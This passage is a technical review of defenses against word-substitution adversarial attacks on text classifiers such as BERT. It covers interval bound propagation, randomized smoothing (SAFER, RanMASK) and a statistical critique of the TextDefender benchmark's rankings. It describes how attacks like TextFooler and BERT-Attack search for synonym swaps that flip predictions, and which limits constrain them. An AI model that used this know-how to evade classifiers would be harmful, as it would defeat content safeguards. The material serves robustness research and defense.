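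H is the entropy of the weights, which is zero when one word carries all the weight and about 1.03 for the weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, so the penalty pushes the search towards real replacements. With a convolutional network (CNN) on IMDB, setting α to 10 raised accuracy under PWWS, the greedy attack with WordNet synonyms, from 61.6% to 75.7%. At α = 15, accuracy under the genetic attack fell again. Dong and colleagues attribute the drop to a search too constrained to find strong shifts.

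Their LSTM kept 79.0% accuracy on IMDB under the genetic attack. Training on a ball around each word gave 20.1%, even with the best radius they tried between 0.1 and 1. On BERT, ASCC raised accuracy under attack from 16.4% to 70.2% but lowered clean accuracy from 92.2% to 77.5%, which is 11 points below that of the undefended LSTM in the same paper.

Dong and colleagues argue that DNE can drift away from real words during the search. However, they did not run DNE, and Zhou and colleagues published better figures for it than Dong and colleagues did for their own method, using an LSTM on IMDB, both under the two attacks and on clean text. Both papers gave the attacker and defender the same synonyms, a condition that the TextDefender benchmark later removed.

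### Bounds that pass through the network

Training on the worst point that a search finds doesn't prove that a model is robust, because the search may have missed a worse one. Interval bound propagation (IBP) instead calculates how far any permitted replacement could move each number inside the network. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019) and *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (Huang, Stanforth and colleagues, 2019) brought IBP from image classification to text.

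In the version by Jia and colleagues, the calculation starts by enclosing a word's synonyms in a box. For "quick", "fast" and "rapid", the first coordinate a runs from 2 to 4 and the second coordinate b from 1 to 4. The box has twice the area of the triangle. Each layer then turns limits on its inputs into limits on its outputs. Suppose the first layer computes u = a − b and v = a + b, and the second computes a final score of v − u − 1, where a score above zero means "positive":

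| | u | v | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| quick | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| fast | 3 | 5 | 1 |
| rapid | −1 | 7 | 7 |
| Limits from the box | −2 to 3 | 3 to 8 | −1 to 9 |

All three words give a positive score, but the computed lower bound is −1, so IBP cannot certify the prediction. The calculation pairs the smallest v with the largest u, although no single point in the box produces both. Each further layer can loosen the bound in the same way.

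The remedy in both papers is to train networks whose limits stay tight. The objective of Jia and colleagues is

(1 − κ) · L + κ · L_upper

where L is the ordinary loss, L_upper is the largest loss that the limits allow, and κ sets the balance between them. They widened the boxes gradually during training. They also added a learned layer that rearranges the word vectors so that each group of synonyms fills its box better, and without it they could not certify more than 52.2% of their IMDB development set.

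Huang and colleagues limited the number of substitutions to δ per text. For one substitution, they took the hull of the original text and all versions with a single changed word. For larger δ, they stretched that hull by a factor of δ around the original, which covers every combination of δ changes. They avoided using a box around the whole text because it would include versions with every word changed.

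A developer needs a bounding rule for every operation in the network, so the method depends on the architecture. Jia and colleagues derived rules for the multiplications in LSTMs and for attention, the operation that lets a model weigh words against each other. Their LSTM still did worse than their CNN, with 63.0% of IMDB reviews certified compared with 74.2%, probably because slack accumulates along the LSTM's long chain of computations. Zhou and colleagues credit Shi and colleagues (2020) with the first verification method for transformers, the family of networks to which BERT belongs, using a technique similar to IBP. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022), which introduced a method called CISS, reports no usable result for IBP on full-size BERT because the limits widen exponentially with depth. The TextDefender benchmark, which used BERT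 throughout, lists the IBP methods in its survey but tests none of them.

### Random replacement and a vote

Randomized smoothing makes many randomly altered copies of a text, classifies each with an ordinary model (the base classifier) and returns the most common label. It does not require examining the network's internals.

Random replacement can help even without a proof. *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) describes a defense that swaps words for random synonyms before the classifier processes the text. This may turn an attacked text back into a version that the model classifies correctly. Each round of training uses new substitutions, so the model trains on many versions of each text without enlarging the training set.

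SAFER adds a guarantee. Ye, Gong and Liu (2020), in *SAFER*, give each word a sampling list, which is wider than the set of synonyms the attacker may use. A random copy Z of the text X replaces every word with a random entry from its list. The score of a label c is the share of copies that receive it:

g(X, c) = P( f(Z) = c )

The proof compares the sampling lists before and after an attack. Suppose an attacker changes "quick" to "rapid", each word has a list of 100 entries, and 98 entries appear on both lists. Then 98% of the random draws are equally likely for either word, and the base classifier gives the same label to the same drawn text whichever word it came from. If several words change, the overlaps multiply. The share of the vote that an attack can affect is therefore at most

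q_X = 1 − q_1 × q_2 × … × q_R

where R is the number of words the attacker may change and q_i is the smallest overlap between the list for word i and the list for any of its synonyms. When R is smaller than the length of the text, the formula uses the words with the smallest overlaps. The correct label can lose at most q_X of the vote, and the runner-up can gain at most q_X. The prediction is certified if the correct label y leads the runner-up y_B by more than both together:

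g(X, y) − g(X, y_B) − 2q_X > 0

If a text has five replaceable words, each with an overlap of 0.98, q_X is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 0.096. A vote of 80% to 20% passes because its margin of 0.60 exceeds 2q_X, about 0.19, by 0.41. With 50 such words, q_X is about 0.64, and even a unanimous vote fails because its margin of 1 is less than 2q_X, about 1.3.

Long reviews therefore need almost perfect overlap, which SAFER gets from the way it builds the lists. Ye and colleagues treat two words as connected if a chain of synonyms leads from one to the other. A word's list holds the 100 most similar connected words, or the whole connected group if it is smaller. All members of a small group share one list, so their overlap is exactly 1. Replacing one with another therefore does not weaken the certificate, but the smoothed classifier also cannot distinguish between them.

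Jia and colleagues had considered merging connected words outright. With their synonyms, 19,122 words out of 50,000 would have fallen into a single group that included "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". SAFER's cap on list length limits this damage, and Ye and colleagues measured the effect of the cap on a CNN with IMDB:

| Maximum list length | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
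| 20 | 88.47% | 65.58% |
| 50 | 88.48% | 77.32% |
| 100 | 88.09% | 81.16% |
| 250 | 84.83% | 79.98% |
| 1,000 | 67.54% | 65.13% |

List length may also explain an apparent conflict with the results of Zhou and colleagues. They tested a simple form of random replacement, applied in training and averaged over at test time, and their CNN kept only 13.3% accuracy on IMDB under the genetic attack. Their version sampled only from a word's direct synonyms, so the lists before and after an attack had less in common. DNE lost most of its protection for a similar reason when they removed the synonyms of synonyms.

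### Random masking, with a worked certificate

SAFER's proof holds only if the defender's synonym table includes the attacker's replacements. In *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023) object that defenders cannot know or restrict which replacements an attacker uses. Their method, RanMASK, hides randomly chosen words. BERT's original training prepares it to handle hidden words, and further training on masked texts adapts it to the task.

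Consider a text of h words, of which each copy keeps k, and an attacker who changes d words. If a copy keeps none of the changed positions, it is identical before and after the attack and receives the same label. The number of ways to choose k positions from h is C(h, k), and C(h − d, k) of them avoid all the changed words. The share of copies that keep at least one changed word is therefore

Δ = 1 − C(h − d, k) / C(h, k)

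Only these copies can change their vote. Some of them were not voting for the winning label anyway, so the loss is at most βΔ, where β is the share of these copies that voted for the winner before the attack. If p is the winner's share of the vote on the original text, the certificate requires

p − βΔ > 0.5

The winner then keeps more than half of the vote, and no other label can overtake it.

Take a 43-word news item with 90% of its words masked, so that each copy keeps four. Suppose the base classifier labels 960 of 1,000 random copies "sports". The true share over all possible copies could be a little lower than 0.96, and the standard Clopper-Pearson calculation puts it at 0.94 or more with 99% confidence. Setting β to its largest possible value of 1 gives these results:

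| Words changed (d) | Copies affected (Δ) | Guaranteed vote for "sports" | Certified? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.179 | 0.761 | yes |
| 5 | 0.402 | 0.538 | yes |
| 6 | 0.465 | 0.475 | no |

The label "sports" is safe against any change to any five words. If β were 0.9, the guaranteed vote for six changes would rise to 0.94 − 0.9 × 0.465, or about 0.52, and the certificate would cover a sixth word. Zeng and colleagues introduced β to tighten the bound, but they have to estimate it by sampling.

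They certified over half of AG News texts against any five changed words, and over half of SST-2 texts against any two. These changes include misspellings, made-up words and even replacing "excellent" with "terrible", since the formula for Δ doesn't account for meaning. For a short sentiment sentence, a certificate for several words may cover changes that should reverse the label, so certifying against more changed words isn't always better.

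### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy is the share of test texts that the model classifies correctly with a valid certificate. The main papers report these figures:

| Paper and model | Dataset | Changes covered | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues, CNN | IMDB | every word; up to 8 counter-fitted neighbours each, filtered by a language model | 74.2% |
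| Jia and colleagues, bag of words | SNLI | same list, second sentence only | 72.7% |
| Huang and colleagues, shallow CNN | SST film-review sentences | up to 3 words; synonyms from the paraphrase database PPDB | 76.5%, by checking every version |
| Ye and colleagues, SAFER on CNN | IMDB | every word; counter-fitted neighbours with cosine similarity of at least 0.8 | 81.16% |
| Ye and colleagues, SAFER on BERT | IMDB | same list | 87.35% |
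| Ye and colleagues, SAFER | Amazon reviews | same list | 24.92% |
| Zeng and colleagues, RanMASK | AG News | any change to any 5 words | over 50% |

Each row covers a different set of changes, so the figures are not a ranking. When Ye and colleagues ran Jia and colleagues' method with their own synonym list, it certified 79.74% of IMDB reviews, over five points more than in the original paper. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* reports 76.45% for CISS on IMDB and 90.58% on Yelp reviews, higher than every method it was compared with. The IMDB figure is 11 points below the one Ye and colleagues give for SAFER on BERT. The CISS paper also criticizes SAFER for connecting unrelated words, and shows SAFER's clean accuracy falling from 96% to 82% as its robustness rises.

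Certified accuracy is a lower bound on true robustness within the stated set of changes, because some texts without a certificate may still be safe. Accuracy under attack is an upper bound, because a better search might find successful attacks that the first one missed. Jia and colleagues report both for their CNN on IMDB. The IBP-trained model kept 75.0% accuracy under the genetic attack and had a certified accuracy of 74.2%, so its true robustness is known to within one point. A CNN trained with random augmentation scored 35.2% under attack and 0.3% certified, so its true robustness could lie anywhere between those figures. Certifying 1,000 reviews took 5 seconds, while the genetic attack on the same reviews took over three hours.

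Huang and colleagues could close the gap entirely on short texts by classifying every permitted version, at most 5,136 per sentence with three synonym changes. They compared the result with accuracy under HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose replacements:

| Training method and type of change | Under HotFlip | All versions checked |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, synonyms | 76.8% | 74.6% |
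| IBP training, synonyms | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| Adversarial training, misspellings | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| IBP training, misspellings | 73.1% | 73.1% |

The attack missed most of the adversarially trained model's weaknesses to misspellings but few of its weaknesses to synonyms. Accuracy under attack was therefore a fair estimate of robustness to synonyms when the list was short and only three words could change. TextFooler and BERT-Attack use much larger synonym lists, and no one can check every version of a 200-word review, so this result may not hold for those attacks. In the synonym experiment, IBP training lowered clean accuracy from 84.8% to 81.7%.

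A certificate also applies only to attacks that stay within the stated set. Ye and colleagues compare SAFER's 87.35% with undefended BERT, which kept 20.1% accuracy under the TextFooler attack, and conclude that SAFER's accuracy under attack must be at least 87.35%. That follows only for attackers who use SAFER's synonym table. With smoothing, the defender also estimates the vote from a sample, so a certificate holds only at a chosen confidence level, such as 99%, and each prediction requires many runs of the base classifier.

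### Restoring the text before classification

Random replacement and masking disrupt an attacker's wording without trying to recover the original, while other input-transformation defenses try to restore it. RMLM, from 2023, randomly replaces words with synonyms and then uses a BERT model to correct words that don't fit their context. As with BERT-Attack's candidates, a word that fits its context may have the wrong meaning. A model filling the gap after "the food was" has little basis for choosing "excellent" over "terrible" unless the rest of the text indicates which is right.

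Repair and smoothing can work together. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes DiffTextPure, which first adds noise to a text, for example by masking or replacing random words, and then passes it through a denoiser D before the base function f̂:

g(x) = E[ f̂( D(z) ) ]

Here z is the noisy text and E is the average over the noise. The smoothing proof doesn't depend on what happens after the random step, so the denoiser and classifier together can serve as the base classifier. A better denoiser can raise the winning label's share of the vote without changing the noise, and a higher share makes the prediction easier to certify.

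Other recent work varies the random step. *CluCERT* (2025), a paper on certifying large language models, masks random words and replaces them with similar ones before taking the vote. *AdaptDel* (2025) uses random deletion at an adaptable rate.

The TextDefender benchmark predates all of these repair methods. Li and colleagues tested only three defenses that alter the input at prediction time: DNE samples word vectors, SAFER randomly replaces words, and RanMASK randomly masks them. Their ranking therefore gives no evidence on whether restoring the text works better.

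## The TextDefender benchmark and its ranking

Li and colleagues built TextDefender to test published defenses under the same conditions. They trained eleven defended versions of BERT on AG News and again on IMDB, then attacked each with TextFooler, TextBugger and BERT-Attack. Ten of the defenses came from earlier work: adversarial data augmentation, MixADA, PGD-K, FreeLB, TA-VAT, InfoBERT, DNE, ASCC, SAFER and RanMASK. The eleventh, FreeLB++, is their own variant of FreeLB that removes the limit on the perturbation radius and takes more ascent steps. They measured clean accuracy on the full test sets and all other metrics on 1,000 randomly chosen test texts per dataset.

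### Limits on the attacker

Four limits apply to all three attacks. For texts of average length, they work out as follows:

| Limit | AG News item, 44 words | IMDB review, 208 words |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence similarity | at least 0.84 | at least 0.84 |
| Replacements per word | at most 50 | at most 50 |
| Words changed | 30%, or 13 words | 10%, or 20 words |
| Queries (50 × text length) | 2,200 | 10,400 |

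Li and colleagues set the limits on replacements and changed words by running five greedy attacks on undefended BERT and measuring how its accuracy fell as they loosened one limit at a time. They kept the three most effective attacks. They explain that the limit on changed words was necessary because many attacks have none and sometimes alter every word in a text. On AG News, this limit probably stops only the extreme cases, since TextFooler and BERT-Attack changed fewer words on average in their original tests than it allows.

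An attacker can change a smaller percentage of the words in an IMDB review than in a news item, but the reviews are no easier to defend because their length allows more altered versions. By changing 13 words, with 50 possible replacements for each, an attacker can build about 10^33 versions of a 44-word news item, before any similarity check. Changing 20 words in a 208-word review gives more than 10^61.

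The query limit barely affects a greedy search. Trying 50 replacements for each of 44 words takes 2,200 queries, and ranking the words takes only 45 more. The highest reported averages are 662 queries per text on AG News and 2,372 on IMDB, far below the limits. The limit does restrict more thorough searches, such as the population-based one that Yoo and colleagues tested. Li and colleagues tried two searches of this kind, found them slow and ineffective under the limit, and left them out. They argue that almost no model can stay accurate against an attacker with a massive number of queries. That may be true, but their figures only cover attackers who stop searching early.

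The similarity threshold of 0.84 comes from a mistake in TextFooler's original code. According to the comments in TextAttack, the open-source library TextDefender uses to run its attacks, that code did not divide by π when converting the angle between two sentence vectors into a similarity. Its nominal threshold of 0.5 was therefore equivalent to 1 − 0.5/π, or 0.84, which allows an angle of up to 29 degrees. Li and colleagues describe the threshold as a cosine, which would allow a slightly larger angle of up to 33 degrees.

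Two other defaults in TextAttack's version of TextFooler matter more for long reviews. It checks similarity over a window of 15 words, and it compares each new version with the previous one instead of the original, the practice Hauser and colleagues criticized. Li and colleagues do not say whether they changed either default. If they did not, a review could differ greatly from the original after 20 changes and still pass the check.

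### Separate synonym sets and averaged scores

DNE, ASCC and SAFER each need a synonym table, and the papers that introduced them used the attacker's own. TextDefender does not allow this. Li and colleagues reason that nobody can dictate which synonyms a real attacker uses, so the benchmark's attackers draw replacements from counter-fitted vectors, while its defenders draw theirs from ordinary GloVe vectors.

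Still, about 70% of the words in the defenders' table also appear in the attackers', and for those words the attackers' lists contain 73% of the defenders' synonyms. The three defenses therefore trained on many of the replacements the attackers can use. The rule matters less against BERT-Attack, which has no fixed table to share.

The paper is inconsistent about where the attackers' synonyms come from. Li and colleagues write in the section on setting the limits that all attackers except BERT-Attack and the misspelling attack DeepWordBug use the nearest neighbours in GloVe. In the section on implementing the defenses, they write that the attackers' synonyms come from counter-fitted vectors and the defenders' from GloVe. If the first description also held for the main experiment, both sides would share a source and the fairness rule would have no effect. The second is more likely to be right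 for TextFooler, since TextAttack's version of that attack uses counter-fitted vectors. Or the preliminary runs may have used GloVe while the main ones did not, in which case the limit of 50 replacements comes from a different kind of list than the main experiment used.

The second rule requires the three ensembles, DNE, SAFER and RanMASK, to average the raw class scores of their random copies (logit averaging) instead of taking a majority vote, which would hide those scores from the attacker. The ensembles use 100 copies per text on AG News and 16 on IMDB, so attacking them takes a lot of computation. Against RanMASK, TextFooler needed 583 queries per AG News item, or about 58,000 runs of BERT at 100 copies per query.

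### Results

These are the figures for AG News, in percent, ordered by accuracy under TextFooler:

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger | Under BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB++ | 95.1 | 51.5 | 55.9 | 41.8 |
| Data augmentation | 94.4 | 38.6 | 43.3 | 42.9 |
| RanMASK | 91.7 | 37.9 | 45.0 | 49.5 |
| MixADA | 94.3 | 37.5 | 36.4 | 39.1 |
| InfoBERT | 95.1 | 31.8 | 36.3 | 42.4 |
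| SAFER | 94.3 | 31.8 | 41.2 | 39.3 |
| FreeLB | 94.7 | 31.6 | 32.9 | 43.9 |
| TA-VAT | 94.8 | 31.0 | 34.2 | 45.0 |
| DNE | 93.9 | 28.7 | 28.2 | 42.4 |
| ASCC | 92.3 | 28.2 | 37.0 | 32.7 |
| PGD-K | 94.7 | 24.8 | 26.7 | 39.4 |
| None (BERT) | 94.5 | 19.1 | 23.5 | 27.2 |

And for IMDB:

| Defense | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger | Under BERT-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB++ | 93.2 | 45.3 | 42.9 | 39.9 |
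| SAFER | 91.5 | 39.5 | 40.0 | 38.5 |
| FreeLB | 93.0 | 29.4 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
| TA-VAT | 93.0 | 28.2 | 22.8 | 19.2 |
| DNE | 90.4 | 28.0 | 26.5 | 27.0 |
| PGD-K | 93.2 | 26.0 | 18.9 | 21.0 |
| RanMASK | 92.3 | 22.0 | 18.0 | 36.0 |
| ASCC | 87.8 | 19.4 | 14.1 | 11.0 |
| InfoBERT | 92.0 | 19.2 | 12.7 | 11.3 |
| Data augmentation | 91.9 | 19.0 | 16.1 | 7.4 |
| MixADA | 91.9 | 19.0 | 11.5 | 7.6 |
| None (BERT) | 92.1 | 10.3 | 5.3 | 5.8 |

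FreeLB++ comes first in five of the six attack columns and ties for the highest clean accuracy on both datasets. Under TextFooler on AG News, it leads the runner-up, data augmentation, by 12.9 points. Li and colleagues claim a gain of 13.6 points over the previous best defense, but that is the lead over RanMASK, which scored slightly lower than data augmentation.

Li and colleagues conclude that adversarial training methods are still the most effective defenses. On AG News, only FreeLB++ supports this, because under TextFooler the four published embedding-space methods (PGD-K, FreeLB, TA-VAT and InfoBERT) all rank below data augmentation, RanMASK and MixADA. These four methods still do better than the commentary suggests. FreeLB adds 12.5 points on AG News and 19.1 on IMDB under TextFooler, and its clean accuracy is slightly above that of ordinary BERT, although Li and colleagues call the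 robustness gains of methods like FreeLB "very insignificant".

MixADA does worse than one would expect from its design. It beats plain data augmentation in only one of six columns, by 0.2 points. It trails by 6.9 points on AG News and 4.6 on IMDB under TextBugger.

Query counts mostly rise with accuracy under attack, because the attacker runs its whole search on each text it fails to change the prediction for. Random ensembles such as DNE raise them further. On IMDB under TextFooler, DNE and TA-VAT have almost the same accuracy, 28.0% and 28.2%, but the attacker makes 1,223 queries per review against DNE and 606 against TA-VAT. Data augmentation and MixADA tie at 19.0%, with 837 and 523 queries. A high query count is therefore weak evidence that a defense will resist attacks.

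### How large a lead has to be

A sample of 1,000 texts leaves some uncertainty in every score. For an accuracy p measured on n texts, the standard error is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

The standard error for FreeLB++, which scores 51.5%, is √(0.515 × 0.485 / 1000), or 1.6 percentage points, so its 95% interval extends about 3.1 points either way. The standard error of the difference between two defenses is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. When both scores are between 30% and 50%, a lead has to exceed about 4 points before it is unlikely to be due to chance in the choice of texts. When both are near 10%, the margin is about 2.6 points.

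| Column | Leader and runner-up, or the pair in question | Lead | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News, TextFooler | FreeLB++ over data augmentation | 12.9 | 4.3 |
| AG News, TextBugger | FreeLB++ over RanMASK | 10.9 | 4.4 |
| AG News, BERT-Attack | RanMASK over FreeLB++ | 7.7 | 4.4 |
| IMDB, TextFooler | FreeLB++ over SAFER | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| IMDB, TextBugger | FreeLB++ over SAFER | 2.9 | 4.3 |
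| IMDB, BERT-Attack | FreeLB++ over SAFER | 1.4 | 4.3 |

These margins treat the two samples as independent. If every defense faced the same 1,000 texts, the true margins are probably somewhat smaller, because a text that is hard for one model tends to be hard for another. Calculating them would require results for each text, but Li and colleagues report only totals. However, twelve models make 66 pairs per column, so a few differences will pass a 95% test by chance.

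By this standard, some defenses in the AG News column for TextFooler cannot be ranked against each other. FreeLB++ is clearly first. Data augmentation, RanMASK and MixADA come second, within 1.1 points of each other, so their order is not meaningful. InfoBERT, SAFER, FreeLB, TA-VAT, DNE and ASCC form a third group, spread over 3.6 points. PGD-K is at or just below the bottom of that group, but still clearly better than no defense.

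The IMDB margins for SAFER may be too small, because the results for DNE, SAFER and RanMASK may come from 200 texts rather than 1,000. All nine of their IMDB accuracies under attack are multiples of 0.5, as any percentage of 200 texts must be, while the other rows contain values such as 10.3 and 42.9. With 1,000 texts, only one possible value in five is a multiple of 0.5, so the chance of getting nine is about one in two million. The attack success rates also fit a sample of 200. RanMASK's accuracies of 22.0%, 18.0% and 36.0% would be 44, 36 and 72 reviews out of 200. If the model had classified 173 of the 200 correctly before the attack, the success rates would be 74.6%, 79.2% and 58.4%, which match the reported values.

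Li and colleagues therefore seem to have attacked the three ensembles on 200 reviews, presumably to save computation, although they state 1,000 for all methods. The same pattern appears in the RanMASK paper, where Zeng and colleagues also state 1,000 texts per dataset but report IMDB accuracies that are all multiples of 0.5, for every defense. With 200 reviews for SAFER, the margin of error for its comparison with FreeLB++ grows from 4.3 to about 7.4 points. None of the three IMDB leads exceeds that margin, so the results don't establish which of the two is better on IMDB. Both remain well ahead of every other defense except RanMASK under BERT-Attack.

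RanMASK's initial score of 173 out of 200 is 86.5%, but its stated clean accuracy on IMDB is 92.3%. That gap of almost six points is large even for a sample of only 200 reviews. Either the sample was unusually hard for RanMASK or the attacked model had different settings. Scaling RanMASK's results up to the stated clean accuracy would add 1 to 2.5 points and move it up by at most one place in any column.

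Sampling error covers only the choice of test texts. Training BERT twice with different random seeds also gives somewhat different classifiers, and Li and colleagues report neither repeated runs nor any measure of spread for their main results. For FreeLB with no radius limit on AG News, they report an accuracy under BERT-Attack of 48.2% in the preprint and 42.5% in the conference paper. They do not explain the revision, which may reflect a new run or new settings. A gain of the same size, 5.7 points, would lift FreeLB++ from seventh place to second in the corresponding column of the main results.

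### Where the order changes

The clearest exception to FreeLB++'s lead is on AG News under BERT-Attack, where it ranks seventh. Its score of 41.8% is 2.1 points below that of the original FreeLB, which it beats by about 20 points under the other two attacks. The rank is imprecise, since every defense from second to tenth scores within 3.2 points of FreeLB++. RanMASK's first place is firmer. RanMASK never needed a synonym table, so an attack that generates its own candidates does not put it at a disadvantage. The same is true of FreeLB++, however, and Li and colleagues do not discuss why their method gains so little here.

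An attacker can also choose whichever of the three attacks works best against a given defense. On AG News, the lowest scores across the three attacks are 41.8% for FreeLB++, 38.6% for data augmentation and 37.9% for RanMASK. On IMDB, they are 39.9% for FreeLB++ and 38.5% for SAFER. FreeLB++ is still first on both datasets, but its lead falls from 12.9 to 3.2 points on AG News and from 5.8 to 1.4 on IMDB, and neither smaller lead exceeds the sampling margin. Running all three attacks on every text would lower all of these scores.

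The order also differs between datasets. Under TextFooler, RanMASK drops from third on AG News to seventh on IMDB, and InfoBERT drops from a tie for fifth to ninth. Data augmentation falls from second to a tie for last, while PGD-K climbs from last to sixth. The rank correlation between the two datasets (1 for identical orders, 0 for no relation, −1 for reversed orders) is about −0.06 for the eleven defenses under TextFooler. Without FreeLB++, which is first on both, it is −0.41, though a value of that size can easily arise by chance with ten methods. Apart from FreeLB++, a defense's rank on AG News was not a useful guide to its rank on IMDB.

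Li and colleagues attribute the lower scores on IMDB to the length of the reviews, which gives an attacker more possible substitutions to search. This explains the lower scores but not the change in ranking. For data augmentation, length could plausibly explain both, since the few texts it adds cover a smaller share of the possible attacks on a long review. The ensembles also averaged over only 16 copies on IMDB instead of 100. That cannot be the main reason for RanMASK's fall in the ranking, since SAFER used the same number of copies and rose from joint fifth to second.

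SAFER's rise also contradicts Li and colleagues' claim that RanMASK performs best among the certified defenses when none of them has access to the attacker's synonyms. The claim holds on AG News, but on IMDB, SAFER beats RanMASK by 17.5 points under TextFooler and 22.0 under TextBugger.

Earlier results for the same methods also cast doubt on the lower rankings. Zeng and colleagues, whose team overlapped with the benchmark's, tested RanMASK on IMDB with RoBERTa as the base model and a harsher version of TextFooler, which left the undefended classifier with 0.5% accuracy. RanMASK with averaged scores kept 23.5%, while FreeLB kept only 3.5%. In TextDefender the order is reversed, with 22.0% for RanMASK and 29.4% for FreeLB. FreeLB may help on long texts only when the attacker is weaker.

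The RanMASK results on AG News with BERT are harder to explain. Zeng and colleagues report 5.6% under TextFooler for the undefended model and 47.3% for RanMASK with 90% of the words masked and the scores averaged. Under TextDefender's tighter limits on the attack, the undefended model rises to 19.1%, as expected, but RanMASK with the same masking rate falls to 37.9%. A weaker attack should not lower a defense's score. Differences in training may be responsible, but this can't be determined without repeated runs.

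### Advantages, tuning and missing defenses

Data augmentation had an advantage that the other defenses lacked because, as Li and colleagues point out, the defender has to know the attack in advance to produce the extra training texts. They do not specify which attack supplied the texts or whether it used the defenders' synonyms. Knowing the attack may account for much of data augmentation's second place under TextFooler on AG News, and a defender facing an unfamiliar attack should expect less. The advantage was of little use on IMDB, where data augmentation kept 7.4% accuracy under BERT-Attack and ordinary BERT kept 5.8%, a difference within the sampling margin.

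FreeLB++ also had an advantage in how its settings were chosen. Li and colleagues took the settings for the ten earlier defenses from the original papers, where they had often been chosen for clean accuracy or for other tasks. For FreeLB++, they chose 30 ascent steps on AG News, the number at which accuracy under attack peaked in their trials, and 10 on IMDB. They also write that they tuned all settings on a separate development set, which is hard to reconcile with using published ones. If the older methods did keep their published settings, part of FreeLB++'s lead comes from tuning for this test, and a similar search might have improved PGD-K or TA-VAT.

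The comparison accounts for computation only through the query counts. Training with thirty ascent steps takes about thirty times as many passes through the network as ordinary training, but the finished classifier runs at BERT's normal speed. RanMASK and SAFER take less computation to train but need 100 runs for each AG News prediction. For a service that classifies millions of texts, the extra computation per prediction could matter more than a few points of accuracy under attack.

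TextDefender omits several strong defenses, including interval bound methods, which had not scaled to BERT, and discrete adversarial training that regenerates its attacks as the model changes, such as Yoo and Qi's A2T or Ivgi and Berant's online training with BFF. Li and colleagues' only test of training on real substituted words is static data augmentation, which gained far less than the regenerated version in Ivgi and Berant's experiment on IMDB. TextDefender therefore shows that FreeLB++ beats one-time augmentation, but not how it compares with the regenerated kind. Wang and Lin's *Tougher Text, Smarter Models* later extended the comparison to more datasets, models and tasks, including paraphrase identification.

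## How much the gains shrank without shared synonyms and voting

TextDefender does not let defenses use the attacker's synonym table, and it requires random ensembles to average their scores instead of voting. Li and colleagues lifted these rules one at a time for some of the defenses on AG News. Undefended BERT keeps 19.1% accuracy under TextFooler, so a defense's gain is its accuracy under attack minus 19.1 points. Comparing the gain with and without each rule shows how much of it depended on shared synonyms or voting.

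### Hiding the attacker's synonyms

SAFER replaces words with random synonyms, while DNE and ASCC train on blends of synonym vectors. All three need a table. Li and colleagues ran each one with the attacker's own table and with a separate one, averaging SAFER's and DNE's scores in both runs. Under TextFooler, the accuracies in percent were:

| Defense | Attacker's table | Separate table | Gain with attacker's table | Gain with separate table | Share of gain left |
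|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 46.6 | 31.8 | 27.5 | 12.7 | 46% |
| DNE | 44.9 | 28.7 | 25.8 | 9.6 | 37% |
| ASCC | 39.0 | 28.2 | 19.9 | 9.1 | 46% |

More than half of each gain disappeared. With 1,000 test texts, each share has a sampling error of about ±13 to 17 percentage points, so DNE's lower share is not evidence that it depends more on the table than the others do. DNE's 44.9% may also be slightly high, because its attack success rate implies that it classified 97.6% of the attacked texts correctly before the attack, four points above its stated clean accuracy. The two figures agree for SAFER and ASCC.

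Under TextBugger, SAFER kept 55% of its gain, ASCC 65% and DNE 25%. DNE's loss doesn't fit the expected pattern. One would expect smaller losses under TextBugger because it also misspells words, and no synonym table covers misspellings. Clean accuracy changed by less than a point in every case.

These losses explain much of why the three defenses rank poorly in the main comparison. With the attacker's synonym table, SAFER, DNE and ASCC would rank second, third and fourth under TextFooler on AG News, behind FreeLB++. With a separate table, they rank between joint fifth and tenth. FreeLB, which uses no synonym table, gains 12.5 points on the same test, about as much as SAFER and slightly more than DNE and ASCC.

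The defender's separate table still shared about 70% of its words with the attacker's table and, for those words, 73% of its synonyms. If all the synonym lists were equally long, about half of the defender's entries would also be available to the attacker. The experiment therefore compares full knowledge of the attacker's table with partial knowledge, and a defender facing a completely unfamiliar table might lose more.

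However, Li and colleagues measured the share of the defender's synonyms that the attacker also had, and robustness depends more on the share of the attacker's synonyms that the defender trained on. Suppose a defender has ten synonyms for "quick", and seven of them are among the attacker's 50. The overlap is 70%, but the defender never trained on the attacker's other 43 synonyms. Li and colleagues do not report how long the defenders' lists were, so the share of the attacker's synonyms that the defenders trained on is unknown.

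BERT-Attack provides a rough check because it generates candidates from context, not from a synonym table that a defense could share. In the main comparison on AG News, SAFER gained 12.1 points over undefended BERT under this attack, DNE gained 15.2 and ASCC gained 5.5. Their average gain of 10.9 points is close to the 10.5 under TextFooler with separate tables. About ten points therefore seems a reasonable estimate of the gain from these methods on AG News when the defender does not know the attacker's source of synonyms.

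### Averaging scores instead of counting votes

For the second rule, Li and colleagues compared majority voting with logit averaging for SAFER and for two versions of RanMASK, which hide 5% and 90% of the words in each copy. The last column below gives the same calculation for Zeng and colleagues, who ran the comparison on AG News with a harsher version of TextFooler that cut undefended BERT's accuracy to 5.6%.

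| Defense | Voting | Averaging | Gain with voting | Gain with averaging | Share left | Share left, Zeng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFER | 78.6 | 31.8 | 59.5 | 12.7 | 21% | 28% |
| RanMASK, 5% hidden | 68.6 | 21.5 | 49.5 | 2.4 | 5% | 12% |
| RanMASK, 90% hidden | 47.9 | 37.9 | 28.8 | 18.8 | 65% | 90% |

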